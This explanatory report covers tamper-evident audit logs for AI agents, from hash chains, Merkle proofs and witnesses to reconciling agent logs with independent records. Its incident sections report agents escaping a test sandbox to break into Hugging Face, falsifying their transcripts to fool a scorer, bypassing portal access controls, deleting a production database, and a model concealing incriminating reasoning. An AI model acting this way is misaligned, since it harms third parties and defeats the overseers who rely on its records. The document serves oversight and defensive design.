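halo-record, a small open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, works in this way. As Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes it, the package runs inside an agent and writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval as one line of a hash-chained file. It stores hashes and redacted summaries in place of the original arguments. A customer of the agent's vendor can check the chain without a key or the vendor's permission. But a vendor could delete an embarrassing Tuesday and recompute the rest, so halo-record also needs a witness, who stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the vendor runs the witness, its numbers prove nothing to the customer, because the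 vendor could change them too. Kuan plans to fund the project by running a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, though it is correct.

A witness can reveal that the vendor deleted a record after a checkpoint, but no checkpoint can reveal an action that nobody recorded. Zhao proves this limit for signed and chained logs generally. Help Net Security presents the witness as the answer to missing records, which is true only of records deleted after a checkpoint.

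### Checking one record without reading the whole log

A reader needs every later record to check record 2 against the latest fingerprint of a hash chain. In a long log that is a lot of data, and the firm may have to show the reader records about other clients. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log keeper whom nobody trusts. Auditors keep the log keeper honest by demanding proof that a given record is still there and that today's log is consistent with the log they saw earlier. Crosby and Wallach used a tree of hashes to keep both proofs short.

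Such a tree is a *Merkle tree*, after Ralph Merkle, who invented it in the 1970s. With four records it looks like this, where L₁ is the hash of record 1, L₂ the hash of record 2, and so on:

```
              R4 = H(p || q)
             /              \
     p = H(L1 || L2)    q = H(L3 || L4)
        /      \           /      \
      L1        L2       L3        L4
```

The top fingerprint, R₄, is the *root*. It depends on all four records, so a checkpoint can contain the root instead of the last fingerprint of a chain.

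An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the log. For record 2, the log keeper supplies only two fingerprints from the rest of the log, L₁ and q. The reader hashes record 2 to get L₂, hashes L₁ and L₂ together to get p, and hashes p and q together. If the result is R₄, record 2 was in the log when the firm made the checkpoint.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log begins with exactly the records of a shorter one. When the log had three records, its root was R₃ = H(p ‖ L₃). The log keeper now supplies p, L₃ and L₄, and the reader checks two things:

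H(p ‖ L₃) = R₃ and H(p ‖ H(L₃ ‖ L₄)) = R₄.

Both calculations use the same p and the same L₃, so the first three records can't have changed between the two checkpoints. If the administrator had edited record 2 in between, p would be different, and the administrator couldn't produce fingerprints that satisfy both equations without breaking the hash function.

Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof needs only one more fingerprint. One million is just under 2²⁰, so a proof for one million records needs at most 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a logging system that uses such a tree and reports a measured proof size of 448 bytes for 10,000 records, the expected 14 fingerprints.

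Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach's figure of 3 KB for a proof from a log of 80 million events. The formula gives 27 fingerprints, or 864 bytes, so their proofs must contain more than fingerprints. A chain requires far more data. For a record in the middle of that log, the reader would need the 40 million records after it, or about 1.3 GB even at 32 bytes per record. Crosby and Wallach also report that their system could add more than 1,750 events a second and answer more than 8,000 audit requests a second.

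A small proof can still be slow to produce if the software is inefficient. Zhang's program loads every hash in the log before picking the few it needs, so producing a proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 records, and a test with 100,000 records was impractical. Zhang expects that loading only the necessary hashes would fix this.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google specified in 2013. A browser confirms that it has reached a bank's real site by checking a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority issues a certificate for the bank's name to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

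Under Certificate Transparency, the certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, and browsers can reject certificates without these promises. The bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The log's operator can't quietly remove a certificate, because the new root would be inconsistent with the roots other people have stored. Zhang notes that the system now covers billions of certificates.

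Unlike these logs, an agent's log usually contains confidential information. A firm can put only a hash of each email in the tree and store the encrypted email elsewhere. To prove to an auditor that an email was logged, the firm provides the email's decryption key and an inclusion proof. The auditor decrypts the email, hashes it, and uses the proof to check that the hash is in the tree.

This separation also lets the firm delete old content and still verify the chain. Once the content's retention period ends, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted content but keeps the row and its fingerprint, and adds a record of the erasure.

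### Different histories for different readers

Even with signed checkpoints, a firm could keep two logs. Suppose it shows its insurer the real log, to support a claim over the press email, and shows its client a version in which the email went to counsel. Both logs are internally consistent and have checkpoints signed by the firm, so the insurer and the client can each verify the log they receive without detecting a problem. Engineers call this *equivocation*, or a fork of the log.

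The client and the insurer can expose it by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover three records but have different roots, the signatures prove that the firm made two contradictory statements. If the client's checkpoint covers three records and the insurer's covers four, they can ask the firm for a consistency proof between the two, which the firm can't produce.

Readers who don't know of each other can't compare checkpoints, but witnesses can do it for them. Before signing a new checkpoint, a witness requires a consistency proof from the last one it signed. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept only checkpoints signed by at least three. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the firm could get enough signatures for two conflicting histories only if some witness signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

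Another option is to publish the checkpoints where everyone sees the same list. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and that no single party can easily rewrite. Their system groups an agent's actions into batches called *epochs* and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then combines the tree's root, M_t, with the previous epoch's result:

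R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1)).

The blockchain stores only R_t and a link to the previous value. If somebody deletes an entire epoch from the log, the next link no longer matches the value before it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve the blockchain for parties who never agreed on anyone neutral. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and where two companies already agree on an auditor, a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. Even with a blockchain, the parties rely on the firm to tell them which account belongs to its log. If the firm secretly kept a second log under another account, a reader who knew only one account wouldn't notice.

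### What agent systems have built and measured

For each action, Agent Flight Recorder records the call the model proposed, any policy check and human approval, what ran, and what changed. It omits the model's reasoning by design. Bindschaedler and colleagues added the recorder's parts one at a time and measured each version on 10,000 simulated actions. They also tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two records.

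| Version | Median time per action | Size per action | Edits and deletions detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| Structured records, no chain | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 0% |
| With roots on a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes | 100% | 100% |

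A microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second, so even the slowest version adds almost no time to a tool call that goes over a network. Every hundredth action took longer because the system closed an epoch. This took about 4 milliseconds, or 30 when it also prepared a blockchain transaction, which a production system could send in the background. For a million actions, the log would grow from about 272 MB to 512 MB. In a replay of 38 actions from real coding agents, the complete system added about 14 microseconds to each.

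The chain missed the edit and the deletion of the last record, because no later record depends on it. The 90% figure also applies only to an attacker who edits a record without recomputing the later fingerprints. An attacker who recomputes them creates a fork. Neither the chain nor the Merkle trees detected any forks, since an attacker who controls the machine can rebuild both. Only the published roots exposed them. These rates mostly follow from the mathematics, so the test shows that the code works as designed.

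Zhang's system, PunkGo, is for people who run agents on their own computers. Agents submit their actions to a central program, which is the only one allowed to write to the log. The median time to record an action was 0.7 milliseconds for reads and about 1.3 for anything else, and the program handled about 400 actions a second on a desktop computer. These times include permission checks and a database write, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Agent Flight Recorder. Zhang also changed the third record of a test log directly in the database. The record no longer matched its hash in the tree, and its inclusion proof failed.

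PunkGo doesn't protect against anyone with administrator rights on the computer, who can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, this is usually the owner. PunkGo can therefore show its owner that an agent hasn't altered the log, but it can't show other people that the owner hasn't altered it. It exports signed checkpoints in a standard format, and publishing these would help, but Zhang hasn't built a way for several parties to compare them.

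The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues instead logs which data a company used to train a model, how the model scored in tests, when it went into service, and who approved these steps or waived a requirement. If a customer complains about a bank's mortgage chatbot, for example, the bank could find out which version was running that day and who had authorised it. A log of only an agent's tool calls wouldn't contain this information. People enter approvals through a command-line tool, and these go into the same file as the automatic entries.

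The file is a plain hash chain whose first record links to the word "GENESIS". A verifier replays the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The prototype has no signatures or outside checkpoints, although Ojewale and colleagues suggest both for more demanding uses. Anyone who can write to the file can therefore recompute the chain. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra work for developers as modest but give no measurements of speed or storage.

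### How often to make a checkpoint

An attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log can rewrite everything recorded since the last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period but cost more, at least on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on a test network how much computation each checkpoint needs, and estimated the fees for 100,000 actions at one action a second.

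| Actions per checkpoint | Recent history at risk | Fees on Ethereum's main network | Fees on a cheaper network built on top of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The fees depend on prices that change from day to day. The second column depends on the agent's pace, because a batch of 100 actions could fill in a few seconds during a burst of work or stay open overnight while the agent is idle. An operator can avoid leaving a batch open that long by also making a checkpoint after a fixed time. A witness who stores two numbers costs far less than a blockchain, so a firm could send that witness a checkpoint after every action. The firm would then have to decide whether the agent should stop work when the witness is unreachable. If the agent continues, as it does in Agent Flight Recorder,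 the period at risk grows until the connection returns.

An agent can do serious harm between two checkpoints. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, less than the shortest interval in the table. For dangerous actions, the harness could record the planned request and send a checkpoint before making it. An attacker who took over afterwards could still falsify the record of the outcome, but not the record that the agent was about to delete the database.

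A dishonest operator might delay checkpoints to leave time for rewriting the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that someone outside should monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. The firm also needs a copy of the records on another machine. If an attacker deletes the whole log, the witness can prove that it contained 10,000 records, but nobody can recover the emails from a fingerprint.

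## What a valid log can leave out

A witness's checkpoint can prove that nobody has changed or removed a record since the firm made the checkpoint. This property is called *integrity*. A log also needs *completeness*, meaning that every relevant action has an entry. If the harness sends an email without logging it, the log is incomplete, but every hash and signature in it is still correct.

An entry can also lack the details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data it returned. They therefore use both an action coverage rate, which measures whether the relevant actions appear in the log, and record fidelity, which measures whether each entry keeps enough fields to reconstruct what happened. A log that listed all the document agent's emails without their recipients would have full coverage but poor fidelity.

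### Turning a statement into a claim

Zhao's firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this because it specifies no policy, period or records. Zhao narrows the claim to say that every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out, and the grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash. The new claim excludes emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient.

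The auditor and the firm agree on a decision rule before anyone looks at the records. It has three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records include every such email, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable** in all other cases. The auditor then names the missing record.

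### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never support a claim like this. The proof rests on these premises:

1. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes the agent log and may sign it.
2. The audited party may leave out an action, but it never records an action it didn't take.
3. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
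4. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose the agent sent emails a and b in March, each with a valid grant. It may also have sent email c without a grant and left c out of its log. The agent log contains the same two entries either way, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

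The same argument applies to any log that the audited party writes alone. Even if the claim is true, an identical log could have come from a history with one extra violation that nobody recorded, so a sound rule can never return "supported". Only an independent record that the extra violation would have changed can rule out that history.

Signatures and checkpoints don't reveal that email c is missing, because the firm computes them from the entries in the log, and c was never logged. Adding witnesses doesn't help, since c's absence doesn't conflict with any checkpoint.

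Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose the records show that the agent sent one email covered by the claim, and the grant log has no grant for it but is complete for the whole period in which somebody could have approved it. Under Zhao's premises, the agent sent that email in every history that fits these records, and any valid grant for it would be in the log. The claim is therefore false, even if most of the other March records are missing.

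The premise that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful, since faulty or dishonest software can write false entries as well as omit true ones. The impossibility result holds without this premise, because allowing invented entries only adds to the histories that fit a given log. But the refutation depends on the premise when the agent log is the only evidence of who sent the email. Without it, the auditor would need evidence from the gateway of which program sent the email.

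### The March emails

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with four emails from the constructed case, for which no agent ran.

| Email | What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19, 4 March | The agent, grant and delivery logs agree on the recipient and attachment | Met P-7 |
| tx-23, 6 March, to the press | A delivery record and a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but no grant in a complete grant log | Broke P-7 |
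| tx-31 | An agent log entry that names no grant; the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | A delivery record, but no entry in the agent log and no matching grant | Undecidable |

The press email contradicts the March claim by itself.

For tx-31, a storage migration destroyed an hour of the grant log. The surviving records contain no grant for this email, but the lost part may have contained one, so the auditor can't report a violation but can report the loss of the log as a separate failure. The agent's entry also lacks a *correlation identifier*, a label that lets an auditor match the records of one email across several logs.

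The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but it contains only three external emails with attachments, while the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which happened because the gateway recorded only the account. Zhao recommends that the gateway also record which client program sent each email.

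Even without the press email, the claim wouldn't be supported until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant.

### Approvals bound to arguments

Zhao's comparison of two histories also applies to the "confirm" click of 6 March, which only the harness recorded. The records could be the same if nobody had approved the email but the harness had logged a confirmation anyway.

A real approval has the same problem if its record is too vague. If the authorization server records that a user approved sending the lease but omits the recipient, an auditor can't tell whether the user approved sending it to counsel or to the press. An approval record must include every argument that determines the effect, which for P-7 means the recipient and the attachment's hash. Agenra's single-use approvals apply the same principle before a call runs, whereas these grants let an auditor check the call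 afterwards.

The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) similarly states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It recommends that the agent pass the confirmation to the authorization server, which can ask the user through a phone app. The draft is unfinished, and it notes that the protocol it suggests for this fits poorly when an agent needs approval mid-task.

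A September version of the draft lists what an audit record must contain at minimum. Zhao points out that the list includes the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A firm could therefore keep every field on the list and still have no record of whether an email went to counsel or to the press.

Zhao prefers one approval for a defined batch of documents over a separate approval for each email. People who have to confirm every action may come to trust the agent's requests without checking them.

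### Testing a second record

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that writes false records. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's harness falsify the log during the run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model did not produce in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false records. A second log kept outside the harness, called a ledger, revealed the falsification in all 28.

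The ledger combines records from a proxy between the harness and the model, which logs every request and reply, and from the agent's sandbox, which logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log were invented or altered.

The 28 runs were the easiest test, because the researchers already knew what was false. They also changed one item in each of several other logs, then checked each log separately without comparing it with the original.

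| Test | Changes found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False entries written during the run | 28 of 28 | not measured |
| New logs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with extra exceptions |
| Another company's model, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The rules need exceptions because a harness legitimately writes some text itself, such as error messages. In the five-format test, the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading the logs, so the drop from 37 false alarms to 1 isn't a fair measure. The test with rules fixed in advance is better evidence.

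A model can also fool the comparison. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that the program would miss. Of 100 attempts, 35 got through because the original rules checked only whether a sentence appeared in the ledger, not how many times. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged two of 21 honest logs from one harness.

Software that isn't malicious can also leave gaps in a log. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or for an invalid argument in 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, so the log wasn't missing any effects, but an auditor reading it would not learn that the model had attempted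 those calls.

Reading the log more carefully is a poor substitute for a second record. In one test, researchers altered logs in ways designed to be hard to notice. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. In a separate test, two models couldn't distinguish logs with a missing reply from unaltered logs.

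Dai and colleagues also tested a harness that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the false result also appeared in the recorded model traffic. The sandbox's records still revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because they contained the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. But an exit code shows little else. If the harness falsifies the content of the run's last tool result, which never goes back to the model, the ledger contains nothing to compare it with.

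The study covered five coding agents and 14 tasks. One operator ran all the tasks, and none took longer than seven minutes. An office agent would need different second records.

### Reconciling the two records

To support a claim of compliance, the auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that any violation would have changed. For the document agent's emails, the mail gateway can keep that record. The auditor then *reconciles* the logs:

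1. For each delivery in the gateway's log, find the matching entry in the agent log. If there isn't one, the agent log is incomplete or somebody else used the account.
2. For each email in the agent log, find the matching delivery. If there isn't one, the email may never have left, or it may have left by another route.
3. For each delivery, find a grant that a person approved beforehand and that names the same recipient and attachment.

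Let G be the set of emails the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March, and let A be the set of emails with a valid prior grant. The claim is true exactly when

G ⊆ A.

If the gateway's log is complete and identifies the sender, it gives the auditor G. The authorization server's log gives A. The auditor can then support the claim without the agent log. The agent log is still useful for finding what the agent was doing when it sent an email, and the comparison shows whether the harness logs its actions reliably.

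This works only under complete mediation, when no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao therefore says an audit can't rule out actions that bypass every recorded path. To reduce this risk in the tests with another company's model, Dai and colleagues made the logging proxy the only way out of the sandbox. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

Whoever keeps the second record must also be honest. At Zhao's firm, the IT department runs the gateway and a separate identity team runs the authorization server. This separation may satisfy a manager who wants to check the team that runs the agent, but it is less convincing to a client who suspects the whole firm, since the same management could instruct all three teams.

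The client would need a copy outside the firm's control. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from those 84 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. A provider's copies can show what the model requested, but not whether an email went out. A witness can also store checkpoints of the gateway's log, which would expose the firm if it later deleted the record of a delivery from that log.

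A mail gateway doesn't record deleted files or bank transfers, so each kind of consequential action needs its own second record. Zhao suggests limiting these records to the fields the decision rule requires, since every copy of confidential information is another place it can leak from. Zhao hasn't tested how often auditors who use this method reach the right verdict.

### What the approver understood

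The grant log can show that a user approved sending a particular file to `press@example.net`, but not whether the user opened the file or recognised the address. Zhao also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from its owner, but a colleague using the owner's unlocked laptop would leave the same record.

The agent may also have misled the user. If it described the file as a press release, the user may have approved it without knowing it contained confidential notes. The hash in the grant proves which file the user approved, but not what the user believed it contained. A record of the text on the approval screen would show what information the user had, though not whether they read it.

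### Whether logged reasoning shows the cause

Many models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers log these traces, including how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. Such a log would be valuable after an incident like the press email. But the model writes the trace, and it may not describe the computation that led to the action.

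A proxy on the model's connection can prove that the model produced the text, but not that the text is true. Dai and colleagues make the same point about the agent's statements in their ledger.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can fail to reflect a model's reasoning, each with its own test:

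- The model may have settled on an answer before it writes the reasoning, which is then only a justification. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing a chain of thought, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can alter the text and check whether the answer gets worse as expected.
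- The model may encode information in its choice of words, which is called *steganography*. Researchers can paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops.

No single test detects all three problems. Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models and found that none of the companies reports a full set of tests for them. Even a full set would measure how a model behaves across many cases, so an auditor couldn't use it to determine whether one paragraph in the March log gives the real reason for one email.

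There is also evidence that models' explanations contain real information about how they decide. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what the tested model would answer in a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

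gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 9/30, or 30%. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought were used instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

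But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason for its first answer.

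Mayne and colleagues tested models on short questions, not on choosing tool calls as agents, and they didn't test explanations that a model writes after an accident, such as the PocketOS agent's apology. An explanation can also help predict behaviour without describing its cause.

Reasoning traces may be getting less informative in some newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, and most of its concerns come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman cite a milder statement from Google DeepMind, which found Gemini 4 Argon harder to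 monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

Reading these traces can still help people catch harmful behaviour. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that monitoring the chain of thought would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running. An investigator can also use the traces as leads. If the document agent's trace for 6 March mentions an instruction in one of the folder's files, the investigator should look for that file. But a planted instruction may have caused the email even if the trace doesn't mention one.

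## Using the record after an incident, and what the law requires

A log helps limit harm only if a person or a program reads it in time to stop the agent. Someone has to notice a warning, work out what it means and halt the agent, and each step takes time. An agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds, too quickly for any review of the log to have saved it. Reading the log is more useful against an agent that needs days to do its damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

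### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym in an environment it meant to keep off the internet. The agents exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages to reach the internet, and from there they got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, the highest being 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, an average of one action every 11 seconds. Help Net Security calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without a break to read all the actions from the five days.

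Hugging Face therefore used language models for much of the reading. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a model that sorts security alerts helped to spot the intrusion, and other models then analysed the recorded actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused the work, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

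Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, a little over two days after they first extracted data from a production machine. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The 17,600 actions include only those Hugging Face could recover. The agents had used an outside company's machine as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. Without these, it would have had only its own platform's logs. It matched the two sets of logs against each other and decrypted most of the commands the agents had hidden.

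### Why attribution took until 20 July

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it. By then, OpenAI had received several warnings, which it lists in its technical report on the incident.

| Date | What came to OpenAI's attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of its research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
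| 5 July | An alert after the package service failed; agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of the rebuilt package service's permissions | Investigated and stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
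| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face about them |

The monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board, but they let the run continue. Another team had seen agents posting messages there in late May. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. More detailed logs would not have fixed the failure to act.

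The match on 20 July required records from both companies. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The match came 11 days after the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction and four days after its disclosure. OpenAI was led to the files by a 19 July alert about agents attacking its own systems, so the attribution depended partly on luck.

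OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor of the models' reasoning flags something. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate in hindsight, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. The new rule to pause when in doubt may therefore matter more than the faster notification.

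### What investigators could establish

OpenAI also gave three outside researchers six days at its offices. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had used the board joined the attack.

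The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing a small part, often because an agent's environment had reset and wiped its recent history. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the actions that wrote them, and estimated that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

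At first, OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board. An outside investigator therefore has to check how the company chose the records as well as whether anyone changed them.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had altered the software that ran their commands so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. Their written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, not human investigators. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but careful ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those programs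 read a different record. A hash chain over the transcripts would still have verified despite the false entries, as one did when Dai and colleagues made a harness falsify its own log.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages but couldn't rule it out. A checkpoint of the board stored elsewhere on 13 July would have revealed any later change.

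The two investigations also reached different conclusions about the motive. Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions, inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which could also read their reasoning and messages, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had already decided their own task was impossible. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its actions, but the messages support METR's view, because in them the agents assigned one another work on deceiving the scorer.

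To read this much material in six days, METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made errors that the researchers took some time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. METR also couldn't rule out that the model had lied. According to The Decoder, METR expects it to take weeks or months to investigate fully, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

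### Twelve weeks in Australia, one hour in Britain

Infosecurity Magazine describes two other incidents from 2026 with very different delays. In the first, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching Australian government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a government portal and opened files that weren't public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. The magazine doesn't say when anyone discovered the access, so it is unclear how much of the delay was in noticing it and how much was in reporting it.

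The second incident happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that obscures where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

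The Tor traffic was suspicious whatever it contained, because a test system has little reason to send data that way. The monitor could flag it without analyzing the agent's plan or reasoning. A monitor at the network exit also doesn't depend on the agent to report its own actions. This kind of alert is harder to design for an office agent that sends email all day, because a harmful email looks much like the others.

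### What each record should contain

An investigator of the document agent's email to `press@example.net` would need the following details.

| Field | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent sent the email, and with which version of the model and tools |
| Person acted for | Whose request and permissions the agent was using |
| Arguments | The recipient and the attachment |
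| Policy version and decision | Which rules applied on 6 March, and whether a check allowed the email or never ran |
| Context read before acting | Whether a document in the folder contained planted instructions |

An audit trail can easily fail to identify which agent acted. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents used one shared credential for the package service, so the credential alone couldn't show which of them had acted. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a separate identity, linked to a named owner and to the credentials it uses. The record should also include the versions of the model and the tool descriptions, because a firm may change either between the incident and the investigation.

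The same applies to the policy. If the firm tightens its email rules in April, an auditor in June can't tell from the current text what the gateway should have done in March. The magazine also recommends that the program that makes the decision record it and the inputs it used.

The context takes up the most space and is the most likely to be missing. It matters especially when agents read each other's output, as they did on the message board. Infosecurity Magazine suggests recording where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision. Software can record the first two, but it can't reliably record the third.

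An operator can test this without waiting for an incident. The magazine suggests picking one consequential action from last week and trying to reconstruct it using only existing records.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. Every record must identify the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome. The fields shared by all records don't include the person the agent acted for or the policy version, though a developer could add them to the details of each action.

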